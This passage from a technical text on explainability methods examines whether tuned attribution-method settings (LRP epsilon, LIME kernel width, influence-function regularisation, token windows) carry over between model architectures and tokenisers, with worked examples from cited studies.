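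The simplest response is to keep the default, especially if other people have used it and the user wants comparable results. A common alternative is the one-standard-error rule, which picks the simplest configuration whose score is within one standard error of the best. The best average has a standard error of 0.035, so any window that scores at least 0.285 qualifies, and the rule also picks the default, a window of one. A stricter version uses the standard error of the difference between two configurations, which is 0.022 here because both are scored on the same reviews. The default no longer qualifies because it scores 0.028 below the best, so the rule picks a window of two. The user should decide which version to apply before seeing the scores.

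If the choice matters, it is better to score more reviews. If the averages stayed the same with 500 reviews, the default would trail by four standard errors and the user could safely drop it. A window of three would still score best in only about 65% of the resamples, mostly because a window of four scores almost as well. That instability would be harmless on this measure, since choosing the wrong one of the two would worsen the score by about 0.004.

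## Comparisons across architectures: do tuned settings carry over?

The finding that a window of three scores best on 500 reviews comes from one model. A user who moves from BERT to Llama would like to keep that window, because a new search takes computing time and raises the same questions about luck and bias again. Whether the window is still a good choice depends partly on what the setting refers to.

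### What ties a setting to one model

Some settings assume dimensions that not every model has. An occlusion window in o-MEGA measures 5 by 1,024, meaning five tokens and 1,024 numbers from each token's embedding. BERT's embeddings have only 768 numbers, so the window doesn't fit. Llama 3.1 8B's embeddings have 4,096, so the window fits but hides only a quarter of each embedding at a time. The mismatch with Llama is more dangerous because the program computes something different without raising an error. Defining the window as five whole tokens would let the setting transfer between these models.

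Layer numbers don't transfer directly either. Layer 20 doesn't exist in a model with 12 layers and is a quarter of the way through a model with 80. Users can convert the layer number into a fraction of the model's depth, but two models may not perform the same computations at the same relative depth, so the converted setting still needs testing.

Other settings are sizes whose effect depends on how large the numbers inside the model are. In the first section's LRP example, a unit received contributions of +3 and −2, and an epsilon of 0.5 absorbed a third of its relevance. If another model does the same computation with numbers ten times as large, the contributions are +30 and −20, and the same epsilon absorbs only about 5%. To get the same explanation, the user would have to raise epsilon to 5. The effect of noise levels also depends on the size of the model's numbers, as does that of the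 scaling factor that Hernandez and colleagues set for each model in their work on relation decoding.

Counts of steps or samples are the easiest settings to copy, because they affect the precision of the calculation but not what it estimates. The old count may be too small for the new model, but the user can check this without a quality score by doubling the count and seeing whether the attributions change. Other counts do affect what the method explains. The text covered by a three-token window depends on the tokeniser, and the number of training epochs before a model's weights are saved determines which model is explained.

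### Tracing training data with three networks

In *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured how much settings affect methods that trace a prediction back to training examples. They tested six methods on three pairings of model and dataset: a small network on MNIST (handwritten digits), the convolutional network ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2 (small photographs), and GPT-2 on WikiText-2 (Wikipedia text).

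Most of these methods descend from influence functions, which estimate how a prediction would change if a training example had counted for less. One version gives training example $z_i$ the attribution

$$\tau(z',z_i)=-\nabla f(z')^{\top}\,(F+\lambda I)^{-1}\,\nabla L(z_i),$$

where $\nabla f(z')$ is the gradient of the model's output for the test example and $\nabla L(z_i)$ the gradient of the training example's loss, both with respect to the model's weights. The matrix $F$ records how strongly the training gradients vary in each direction. Inverting it magnifies the directions in which they hardly vary, and small errors there can swamp the result. The regularisation value $\lambda$ limits the magnification.

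To score a configuration, Wang and colleagues trained 50 models, each on a random subset of the training data. For each subset, they added up the attributions of its members to predict the model's output on the test example. The score is the rank correlation between these predictions and the models' actual outputs. This is better evidence than comprehensiveness because the attribution method had no access to the retrained models' outputs.

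They varied one or two settings at a time and left the others at the original papers' defaults. In one experiment, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0001 to 0.01 tripled the score of an influence function. The default $\lambda$ ranges from 0.00001 to 0.01 across three ways of computing the same influence function, so copying the value is risky even between variants of one method.

The choice of training epoch had an equally large effect. Most of the theory assumes fully trained weights, but a user can also compute attributions from weights saved earlier. Weights from epoch 5 gave the best score on MNIST but a poor one on CIFAR-2. Wang and colleagues could not explain why later weights sometimes give worse attributions.

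Wang and colleagues also found that the best value of one setting can depend on another. To save memory, a method called TRAK compresses gradients to a chosen number of dimensions. More dimensions preserve more information, so TRAK's inventors were puzzled when it performed badly with 8,192 dimensions and little regularisation. When Wang and colleagues also tuned the regularisation strength, $\lambda$, the larger number of dimensions worked better. A user who takes the number of dimensions from one project and $\lambda$ from another could therefore end up with a combination that neither project would have chosen.

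The results show that the best values differ between the three situations, but the network and the dataset changed together, so the effect of the architecture can't be separated from that of the data. Epoch 5 may have failed on CIFAR-2 because of ResNet-9, because of the photographs, or because five epochs amount to different amounts of training on different datasets.

### A rule that travels better than a number

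Retraining 50 copies is feasible for a digit classifier and hopeless for a large language model. Wang and colleagues therefore looked for a way to choose $\lambda$ from the trained model alone. Write $g$ for the gradient of the output for a test example. They compute

$$t_k=g^{\top}(F+\lambda I)^{-k}F\,g,\qquad \xi=\frac{t_2}{\sqrt{t_1\,t_3}},$$

average $\xi$ over a set of test examples for each candidate $\lambda$, and pick the candidate whose average is closest to 0.5.

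If $F$ has eigenvalues $\mu_j$ and $g$ has component $g_j$ along the corresponding eigenvector, then $t_k=\sum_j g_j^2\,\mu_j/(\mu_j+\lambda)^k$. When $\lambda$ is much larger than every eigenvalue, the denominators are nearly equal and $\xi$ is close to 1, so the matrix no longer corrects anything. When $\lambda$ is small, the denominators differ widely and $\xi$ is usually lower. A $\xi$ of 0.5 lies between these two cases.

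The justification is partly theoretical. Wang and colleagues proved that, for a smoothed version of the score, raising $\lambda$ still helps as long as another quantity exceeds $\xi$. Computing that quantity would require retraining, so they replaced it with the constant 0.5, which worked in all their experiments.

The rule is attractive for transfer because it doesn't depend on scale. If a second model has gradients ten times as large, $F$ is a hundred times as large, and $\lambda$ must grow by the same factor to give the same relative attributions. A $\lambda$ copied from the first model would therefore be a hundred times too small. Choosing $\xi = 0.5$ on each model makes this adjustment automatically, because $\xi$ stays the same when $\lambda$ and $F$ grow together.

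Wang and colleagues tested the rule in six situations with two attribution methods. Four situations used MNIST, one used ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, and one used a transformer that generates piano music. The chosen $\lambda$ generally did much better than no regularisation and was often close to the best value. Setting $\lambda$ to a fixed quantile of the eigenvalues, a simpler rule that also adapts to scale, did not work consistently for any of the five quantiles they tried. They had no separate situations for confirming the threshold of 0.5, but 0.4 and 0.6 worked about as well, so any overfitting is probably small. The six situations did not include GPT-2, so the rule still needs to be tested on a model that generates text.

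### Three image classifiers tuned on the same pictures

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) compares two convolutional image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, with ViT-B/16, a transformer that processes an image as a sequence of patches. For every model and method, it selects the best configurations on the same 50 images and then scores them on the same 565 test images.

The paper makes each choice twice. The localisation criterion combines three measures of how well the attributions fall on the object that people outlined, so it rewards plausibility. The faithfulness criterion combines three measures of how fast the model's output falls as the highest-ranked parts of the image disappear. These are some of the winning settings:

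| Setting | Criterion | ViT-B/16 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, epsilon | Localisation | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LRP, epsilon | Faithfulness | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| SmoothGrad, noise | Localisation | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| SmoothGrad, noise | Faithfulness | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Integrated gradients, steps | Localisation | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Integrated gradients, steps | Faithfulness | 100 | 20 | 50 |
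| Routing, temperature | Localisation | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Routing, temperature | Faithfulness | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1 |

The noise is a fraction of the range of the input values. Routing, the paper's own variant of LRP, divides relevance in proportion to each contribution raised to the power of one over the temperature. At a temperature of 1, contributions of 3 and 1 receive 75% and 25% of the relevance, as in ordinary LRP. At 0.5 they receive 90% and 10%, so a low temperature sharpens the explanation.

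Epsilon varied the most across models. The most faithful value for ResNet-50 was 2, twenty times the value for ViT-B/16. Since 2 was the largest value searched, the optimum for ResNet-50 may be higher. These results fit the idea that epsilon has to match the size of a model's internal numbers.

Copying a setting might do no harm even where tuning would have selected a different one. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, one criterion selected 100 steps and the other 50, but on the test images the two settings put 51.0% and 50.7% of the attribution on the object. On VGG-16, epsilon values of 0.5 and 1 tied on localisation, and the choice between them came from a tie-break rule. With only 50 images, some of the variation in the table is surely due to chance.

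The chosen temperature depends about as much on the tuning criterion as on the model. On VGG-16, it rises from 0.3 to 0.8 when the criterion changes from localisation to faithfulness, which is a larger difference than that between ViT-B/16 and VGG-16 under either criterion. Someone who copies a setting therefore needs to know which criterion its original user was optimising.

A further experiment kept ViT-B/16 but switched the images to Pascal VOC, reusing the routing settings unchanged. The share of attribution on the object was 0.459, compared with 0.323 for the default, so most of the benefit seen on the first dataset (0.711 against 0.509) remained. The paper did not retune routing on Pascal VOC, so it is unknown how much better retuned settings would have done. It did retune the rival methods, and SmoothGrad's best noise level for localisation fell from 0.2 to 0.1, as large a change as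 between ViT-B/16 and VGG-16 on the original images. Changing the dataset alone can therefore shift a setting as much as changing the architecture, which makes the data-attribution study hard to interpret where it changes both together.

### One pair of weights for four language models

For text, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, used one configuration on several models. Their method, HETA, explains the next token that a language model generates. It gives the earlier token $x_i$ the attribution

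$$M_i\,(\beta S_i+\gamma I_i).$$

The gate $M_i$ measures how much information can flow from the token to the prediction through the attention layers. $S_i$ measures the curvature of the model's output around the token's embedding, to catch effects that a plain gradient misses. $I_i$ is the change in the predicted probabilities when the token is masked. Pramanik and colleagues set the weights $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both to 0.5 for Qwen2.5 3B, GPT-J 6B, Phi-3 Medium 14B and Llama 3.1 70B.

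The support for 0.5 is a search over five pairs of weights in the appendix. Three of the columns are:

| $\beta$ (curvature) | $\gamma$ (masking) | Faithfulness error | Agreement with marked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.179 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.143 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.124 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.254 | 0.68 |

Pramanik and colleagues don't name the model or the data behind this table. They say generally that their ablations use Phi-3 and TellMeWhy, a set of stories, but another ablation in the same appendix uses GPT-J. The table gives one set of results, and they don't report a separate search for each model. In the theoretical part of the paper, they recommend choosing the weights by cross-validation, but they don't do this in their experiments.

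HETA scored highest among ten methods on all four models, but this is limited evidence that its weights transfer. Nobody knows what each model's own best weights would have scored, and HETA's lead is so large that poor weights might have won too. On a test of long-range dependence with GPT-J, it scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, against 2.05 for the runner-up. However, Huang and Chan showed that Soft-NC can reward large attributions whatever their order. A second measure subtracts the attribution on an irrelevant passage from the attribution on the tokens that contain the answer. It can't exceed 1 by definition, but HETA's published values run from 4.25 to 5.10, so they must be on some other scale.

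Terms with equal weights can also have unequal influence, because the formula normalises the gate but not $S_i$ and $I_i$. Suppose both weights are 0.5. If both terms average 2 on one model, each supplies half of the result. If curvature averages 20 on another model and the masking term still averages 2, curvature supplies 91%. Since $S_i$ sums over every embedding dimension, it may well be larger in wider models. Dividing each term by its average on each model would make the weights easier to carry over.

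The paper has better evidence for settings that control precision. Computing the curvature exactly is expensive, so Pramanik and colleagues also tried an approximation that keeps 64 directions, and another that splits the text into overlapping windows of 512 tokens. These are the resulting AOPC scores, where higher is better:

| Version | Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-J 6B | Phi-3 14B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
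| Full | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 64 directions | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Windows | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The order is the same on every model, and keeping 64 directions never lowers the score by more than 0.02. For Llama, even the full version computes curvature only in the last six layers, to save time. This makes Llama's column a little less comparable with the others, and it is another layer setting that had to change with the model.

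### Measuring what a copied configuration loses

A direct test needs two models, A and B, and the same texts for both:

1. Fix the list of configurations, the score's own settings and the default before the search.
2. Find the best configuration for A on the validation texts, and separately the best one for B.
3. Run B on the test texts with the default, with its own configuration and with A's.
4. Swap the roles of A and B and repeat, because settings may carry over better in one direction.

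Let $Q_B(\theta)$ be model B's average test score with configuration $\theta$, where higher is better. Write $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ for the two tuned configurations and $\theta_0$ for the default. Then

$$\text{transfer regret}=Q_B(\theta_B)-Q_B(\theta_A),\qquad \text{share kept}=\frac{Q_B(\theta_A)-Q_B(\theta_0)}{Q_B(\theta_B)-Q_B(\theta_0)}.$$

Suppose the default settings score 0.40 on model B, settings tuned on B score 0.50, and settings copied from model A score 0.43. The transfer regret is 0.07. Copying gained 0.03 over the default, which is 30% of the 0.10 gained by tuning on B. Without the default in the comparison, a user might see that 0.43 is 86% of 0.50 and conclude that the settings had carried over well.

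The share is negative if the copied settings do worse than the default. It can exceed 100% if B's own search happened to pick a slightly worse configuration. With 200 test texts, and the spread of 0.25 and correlation of 0.8 from earlier examples, the standard error of the 30% is about 10 percentage points. A bootstrap over the test texts gives a suitable interval. If tuning B gained only 0.01, the share would be a ratio of two numbers that are mostly noise, and the user should report only the regret.

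Part of the regret may come from the search itself rather than the change of model, since a search on 50 texts can pick a configuration that is mediocre even for A. To estimate this part, the user can tune B again on different validation texts and measure how much the resulting configuration loses on B's test data. Only regret beyond that loss is evidence against transfer.

The published sweeps in *Playing the Network Backward* happen to contain the numbers for one such comparison, from ViT-B/16 to VGG-16. The transformer's most faithful configuration had a temperature of 0.7, an epsilon of 0.1 and an adjustment to the attention layers. VGG-16 has no attention layers, so only the first two settings can move. The table shows how both models respond to the temperature, with epsilon at 0.1. "On object" is the share of attribution inside the outlined object. "Output left" is the average output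 while the top 20% of pixels disappear, so lower is better:

| Temperature | On object, ViT | On object, VGG | Output left, ViT | Output left, VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.705 | 0.685 | 7.60 | 9.64 |
| 0.4 | 0.688 | 0.645 | 7.41 | 9.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.665 | 0.626 | 7.20 | 9.14 |
| 0.6 | 0.613 | 0.633 | 6.88 | 9.00 |
| 0.7 | 0.549 | 0.643 | 6.78 | 8.98 |
| 0.8 | 0.507 | 0.640 | 6.85 | 9.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.482 | 0.630 | 7.02 | 9.17 |
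| 1.0 | 0.467 | 0.618 | 7.25 | 9.25 |

With VGG-16's default settings, a temperature of 1 and an epsilon of 0.5, the remaining output is 9.49. Tuning on VGG-16 selected a temperature of 0.8, which lowers the output to 9.07. The temperature of 0.7 tuned on the transformer lowers it to 8.98, so on this measure the copied configuration does slightly better than VGG-16's own tuned one.

Localisation carried over less well. On VGG-16, the default puts 0.619 of the attribution on the object, the model's own tuned setting of 0.3 puts 0.685 there, and the transformer's tuned setting of 0.4 puts 0.645 there. Copying the transformer's setting therefore keeps 39% of the gain from tuning, with a regret of 0.040. Even VGG-16's own tuned setting did worse than the default on the other two localisation measures. One pair of image models can't settle whether tuned settings transfer in general, but it shows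 that they can transfer well between two models on one score and less well on another.

Regret depends on only two configurations, so it can be small by luck. The rank correlation between the two models' scores uses all of them. For the eight temperatures above, the correlation is 0.95 on the output measure and 0.69 on the share inside the object, which supports the results from the single configurations. A few configurations that fail on every model can produce a high correlation even if the models disagree about all the good ones, so recomputing it for the better half of the list is a useful check. Noise lowers the correlation, so if B's rankings on two halves of its own test data correlate at only 0.6, a correlation of 0.55 with A's ranking is about as high as anyone could expect.

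A user who wants a default for models that don't exist yet needs more than two of them, and the models should come from several families. Two sizes of Llama share their design and much of their training data, so success from one to the other says little about Qwen. The user can leave out one family at a time:

1. Set aside all the models of one family.
2. Rank the configurations on each of the other models, average the ranks within each family, and then average over families.
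3. Take the configuration with the best average rank and measure its regret and share kept on the models set aside.
4. Repeat this for every family.

Averaging results within each model family first keeps five Llama models from outweighing one Qwen model. Each family counts as one independent test, so success in four families is encouraging but doesn't establish a general rule. HETA's four models come from four families, and testing its five pairs of weights on each model would have taken only twenty runs.

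The texts have to stay the same for both models. If model A classifies film reviews and model B answers questions, a large regret could come from the change of task rather than the change of model. A user who cares about changes in both model and data can run all four combinations of two models and two datasets, and compare the regret from changing only the model with the regret from changing only the data.

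### Why raw scores can't be averaged across models

Ranking the configurations on each model before averaging avoids a problem with averaging raw scores, which Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) explain in *Normalized AOPC*. Every model has its own lowest and highest possible AOPC, and these limits depend on how the model uses its input.

Two of their examples are linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model gives the inputs weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second gives them weights of 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and the correct attributions are the weights. Removing the inputs one at a time, from most to least important, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1.0, an average of 0.75. The second model's output falls by 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, an average of 0.90. Both explanations are fully correct, but the second scores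 higher because its model relies mostly on one input.

Interactions between inputs have an even stronger effect. Edin and colleagues built one model that needs only one input of each pair and another that needs both. Any ranking of the inputs scores at most 0.6 for the first model and at least 0.65 for the second, so the worst possible explanation of the second model scores higher than the best possible explanation of the first.

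The limits differ in real language models too. On short Yelp reviews, the upper limit averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the RoBERTa model but poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that compared raw scores across models.

Their remedy is to rescale the score for each model and each text:

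$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{lower limit}}{\text{upper limit}-\text{lower limit}}.$$

For a short text, a program can find the highest and lowest possible scores by trying every order of removal. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues adapted Zhou and Shah's beam search and ran it once for each of the two scores. Keeping five rankings in the beam was usually enough, but a dataset of news articles needed 1,000. With a beam of five, the search took about ten minutes for a 512-token text with BERT.

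Averaging over models shows why this matters for tuning. Suppose the limits are 0.05 and 0.30 on model P, and 0.10 and 0.80 on model Q. Two configurations score as follows:

| Configuration | P, raw | Q, raw | Raw average | P, normalised | Q, normalised | Normalised average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Y | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.52 |

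Y wins on the raw average because Q's scores cover a range almost three times as wide and therefore determine the result, but X wins when both ranges are weighted equally.

Normalising should matter much less for comparing methods within a single model than for comparing models. For one text, it subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same positive number, so their order stays the same. The order of the averages can still shift a little, because each text has its own limits and so gets a new weight in the average. Two models have different limits even on the same text, so normalising can change which one scores higher.

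Edin and colleagues measured this with twelve models of four architectures and eight attribution methods. Kendall's coefficient compares the rankings before and after normalising. It is 1 if they are identical, and every pair that changes places lowers it. In their version, sufficiency is the AOPC when the lowest-ranked tokens go first:

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Methods, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, sufficiency |
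|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

On Yelp, a coefficient of 0.47 means that about a quarter of model pairs swapped order on sufficiency, compared with fewer than 2% of method pairs. This difference is large for sufficiency on the three review datasets and for comprehensiveness on AG News, but it is very small for comprehensiveness on SST-2 and reversed for sufficiency on SNLI.

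Comparing configurations of one explanation method within a model is like comparing different methods within it, so a user who tunes on a single model can usually skip normalising the scores. Several measures of transfer don't need normalising either. Ranks within a model don't depend on the scale of its scores. The share of the gain kept doesn't either, as long as the limits are similar for all texts, because multiplying every score of model B by the same factor multiplies both parts of the fraction equally. Transfer regret does depend on the scale. A regret of 0.07 is more than a quarter of the range on model P but a tenth of it on model Q, so only normalised regrets can be averaged over models.

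Normalising scores removes differences in range but not metric bias, because finding the limits of the range involves deleting or masking tokens, just as computing the score does. The change made to the input can also differ between models. Edin and colleagues replaced removed words with a mask token where the model had one, but used the end-of-text token for GPT-2, which has no mask token.

Large differences between models also remained after normalising. On longer Yelp reviews, the best attribution method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.75 for a BERT model and 0.44 for a RoBERTa model, both trained on film reviews. Edin and colleagues suspect that the RoBERTa model combines words in ways that violate the methods' simplifying assumptions, for example that each word's effect is independent of the others. If so, no settings copied from BERT would close the gap, and tuning on RoBERTa itself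 might not either.

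## Tokenisers: what a setting means when text is split differently

A fair test of transfer uses the same texts for both models, but their tokenisers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Any setting measured in tokens then means something different for each model, even if the user copies the number.

### How tokenisers differ

Most language models build their vocabulary with one of a few algorithms. One of these, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026) notes that these greedy merges can split a word in the middle of a meaningful part, and that training text dominated by English biases the splits in other languages.

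A multilingual model has to divide its vocabulary among its languages. A Spanish BERT keeps "desagradable" (unpleasant) whole, while multilingual BERT splits it into "desa", "grada" and "ble". *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites a finding that the same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another.

### Settings counted in tokens

If tokeniser A splits a 20-word sentence into 22 tokens and tokeniser B splits it into 40, a word averages 1.1 tokens under A and 2 under B.

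| Setting | Tokeniser A | Tokeniser B |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion window of five tokens | about 4.5 words | 2.5 words |
| 90 SHAP samples | about 4 per token | about 2 per token |
| Removing the top 10% of tokens | about 2 tokens | 4 tokens |

To hide as much text as before, a user who moves from A to B needs a window of nine tokens.

Setting removal at 10% of the tokens doesn't fully adjust for the difference between tokenisers. It removes about two words' worth of text in both cases, but B's four tokens may come from four different words. If B splits "disappointing" into "disappoint" and "ing", the explanation may rank only "ing" in the top 10%. Removing "ing" leaves the model with a damaged word that still carries most of the evidence, so comprehensiveness can fall even though the explanation pointed to the right word.

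The number of samples matters more for longer texts. LIME's linear formula has one unknown coefficient per token, plus an unknown constant. A 50-word post has about 55 tokens under A and 100 under B, which gives about 56 and 101 unknowns. Ninety samples can determine 56 unknowns but not 101, so the result under B depends on the penalty that LIME adds to the fit.

Karakaya and Ercetin (2026), in *The Query Channel*, derive a lower limit on the number of samples for LIME and Kernel SHAP. They treat the explanation as a message and each run of the model as one use of a noisy channel, which can convey only a limited amount of information about which $k$ of the $d$ units matter. Identifying them takes

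$$H=\log_2\binom{d}{k}\ \text{bits}.$$

If three words matter in the 20-word sentence, they are probably three of A's 22 tokens but six of B's 40. Identifying those tokens takes 10.6 bits of information under A and 21.9 under B. If the most information a run can provide is the same for both, the minimum number of runs is about twice as high for B. Identifying whole words instead takes 10.2 bits with either tokeniser.

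It is much harder to say how many samples are certain to be enough. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) proves a guarantee for LIME, but the number of samples it requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct units. Going from 22 to 40 units would multiply it by more than 200. In practice, a user can start with the same number of samples per unit and double that number until the attributions stop changing.

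### What LIME's kernel width measures

LIME's kernel width has no meaning without the distance it applies to. Kriš and colleagues report a width of 750 with Euclidean distance as o-MEGA's choice. In the documentation of Captum, the library that supplies o-MEGA's LIME, a copy's weight is

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{2w^2}\right),$$

where $w$ is the width. The library flattens the original input and the altered copy into two long lists of numbers, and $D$ is the distance between these lists. So a width of 750 refers to whatever numbers the program passes to the explanation method.

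For o-MEGA these are probably embeddings, because its occlusion windows are 1,024 numbers wide. Suppose each token's embedding has a length of 2 and LIME replaces removed tokens with zeros. Removing all 40 tokens then gives a distance of 2√40 = 12.6 and a weight of 0.9999. With o-MEGA's other width, 450, the weight would be 0.9996. Every copy would count almost equally with either width, so the choice between them would have no practical effect. For the weight to fall even to 0.9 with the larger width, each embedding would need a length of about 54.

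If a program passed token numbers instead, the result would be worse, because the order of the vocabulary would determine which copies count. A token's number is its place in the vocabulary. Replacing token 500 with token 0 would give a copy a weight of 0.80, while replacing token 5,000 would give it a weight of practically zero.

A width in the hundreds makes more sense for images. Captum's tutorial *LIME to Inspect Image & Text Classification* uses a Euclidean width of 1,000 on a photograph. Hiding a television in the photograph gives a weight of 0.97, which implies a distance of about 245. For its text example, the tutorial uses the cosine distance between embeddings, with a width of 1.

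The original LIME library works differently again. It represents each copy by a list of ones and zeros that records which words are present, and its default width for text is 25. As Mardaoui and Garreau explain, the code multiplies the cosine distance by 100, so the default is really 0.25. They also show that the weight depends only on the share $t$ of distinct words removed:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\cdot 0.25^2}\right).$$

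Removing half the units gives a weight of 0.50 whether there are 22 or 40 of them, so this width can stay the same when the tokeniser changes. With Euclidean distance on the same ones and zeros, the width has to change with the number of units to keep the weights the same. Removing half the units gives a distance of √11 for A and √20 for B, and a width of 3 turns these into weights of 0.54 and 0.33. Multiplying the width by √(40/22) gives 4.05, which restores the weight of 0.54 for B. The LIME library applies the same rule to tables, where the default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. DEEL, which publishes another version of LIME, warns users to adapt the width to the input size, because otherwise all the weights fall close to zero.

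The rule preserves the weights, but the original width may still have been a poor choice. In one example from Mardaoui and Garreau, the word "came" gets a negative attribution at a width of about 0.1 and a positive one above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose between such widths.

### Replacing words and merging tokens

BERT has a mask token that can stand in for a removed word, but many models that generate text have none. DIANNA, another explanation library, expects a tokeniser with a mask token. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) used the mask token for BERT and its successor ModernBERT, and a random embedding for the text generators Pythia and GPT-Neo. In their experiments, masking and deletion produced similar sufficiency scores, so the choice may matter little for some purposes. However, they were scoring passages marked by people,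 whereas a search over explanation methods can favour whichever replacement matches the one used to compute the score.

Even a replacement that every model can process may become different tokens in different models. The LIME library can replace words with the string "UNKWORDZ", which each tokeniser splits in its own way. The user also has to decide whether to replace a three-token word with one mask token or three. Three masks keep the text's length in tokens but reveal that the missing word was rare.

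To compare explanations between models, the user has to turn token attributions into word attributions. Suppose the three pieces of "desagradable" get 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, while "hotel" is a single token with 0.30:

| Rule | desagradable | hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The sum ranks "desagradable" first, while the maximum and the mean rank "hotel" first. The sum is the natural choice for integrated gradients and SHAP, because their attributions are supposed to add up to a fixed total, which the sum preserves. For attributions that are never negative, such as attention weights, the sum favours words with many pieces. If the attributions were random numbers between 0 and 1, a three-piece word would average 1.5 and a one-piece word 0.5. The maximum would narrow this gap to 0.75 against 0.5. The mean would remove it, but it gives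 a low attribution to a word whose meaning lies in one of its pieces.

Methods that work by removing text, such as occlusion, LIME and SHAP, can avoid the merging problem by removing whole words. Captum lets users group tokens for this purpose, and Interpreto, a library for explaining language models, uses words as its default unit. With SHAP, this slightly changes what is measured, because the Shapley value of a whole word generally differs from the sum of its tokens' values.

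Plausibility scores also depend on how text is split. Suppose a reader marks "desagradable" and "hotel", and the explanation finds only the first. Multilingual BERT's tokeniser splits "desagradable" into three tokens and keeps "hotel" as one, so the explanation has found one of two marked words but three of four marked tokens. Kamp and colleagues list the varying alignment between tokens and human markings as a limitation of their comparison, and see "no straightforward solution" for models with different tokenisers. Scoring by words would fix the counting in this example, but models may still differ because they were trained on text split differently.

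### Multilingual and monolingual models

The most direct evidence that tokenisers affect explanation quality comes from *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (Zhao and Aletras, 2024). Zhao and Aletras compared multilingual BERT with single-language BERT models, and the multilingual XLM-R with single-language RoBERTa models. They ran five input attribution methods on every model, using three text classification tasks in each of English, Chinese, Spanish, French and Hindi.

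Zhao and Aletras divided each faithfulness score by the score for random attributions, so a score of 1 is no better than random, and higher is better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The table shows the multilingual model's score minus the single-language model's, averaged over methods and tasks. They left Chinese and Hindi out of this part of their analysis.

| Models | Language | Tokens per word, single-language | Tokens per word, multilingual | Sufficiency difference | Comprehensiveness difference |
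|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | English | 1.115 | 1.179 | +0.078 | +0.079 |
| BERT | Spanish | 1.283 | 1.369 | +0.122 | +0.168 |
| BERT | French | 1.456 | 1.461 | +0.083 | +0.202 |
| RoBERTa | English | 1.125 | 1.319 | −0.143 | −0.378 |
| RoBERTa | Spanish | 1.290 | 1.409 | −0.153 | −0.121 |
| RoBERTa | French | 1.345 | 1.531 | −0.193 | −0.455 |

XLM-R splits words much more often than the RoBERTa models and its explanations score lower, while multilingual BERT splits words only slightly more often than the single-language BERT models and its explanations score higher. Zhao and Aletras report that the gap in tokens per word has a correlation of −0.86 with the gap in sufficiency and −0.91 with the gap in comprehensiveness. Their figures for the RoBERTa pairs appear to come from a larger version of XLM-R. With the base version shown in the table, the correlations are −0.83 and −0.94.

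These correlations rest on six pairs of models that form two clusters, so any other difference between the BERT and RoBERTa pairs, such as training data or size, would produce much the same result. Among the three BERT pairs, the sufficiency gap actually tends to rise with the gap in tokens per word. The French BERT pair is also hard to explain by tokens per word, because its comprehensiveness differs by 0.202 even though its two tokenisers split words almost equally often.

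The larger XLM-R has the same tokeniser as the base version, but its average sufficiency gap to the RoBERTa models is −0.186, compared with −0.100 for the base version. Something other than the tokeniser must therefore also affect the scores.

Zhao and Aletras came closest to isolating the tokeniser by transplanting it. They gave the French RoBERTa's tokeniser to the English RoBERTa and to XLM-R, and built new embeddings for the French tokens from related ones. These are averages over the five attribution methods on the French tasks:

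| Model | Tokeniser | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| French RoBERTa | French | 1.241 | 1.510 |
| English RoBERTa, adapted | French | 1.220 | 1.345 |
| XLM-R, adapted | French | 1.190 | 1.370 |
| XLM-R | Multilingual | 1.049 | 1.055 |

The transplant closed 73% of XLM-R's sufficiency gap and 69% of its comprehensiveness gap. This is much better evidence than the correlations, because the rest of XLM-R started from the same weights.

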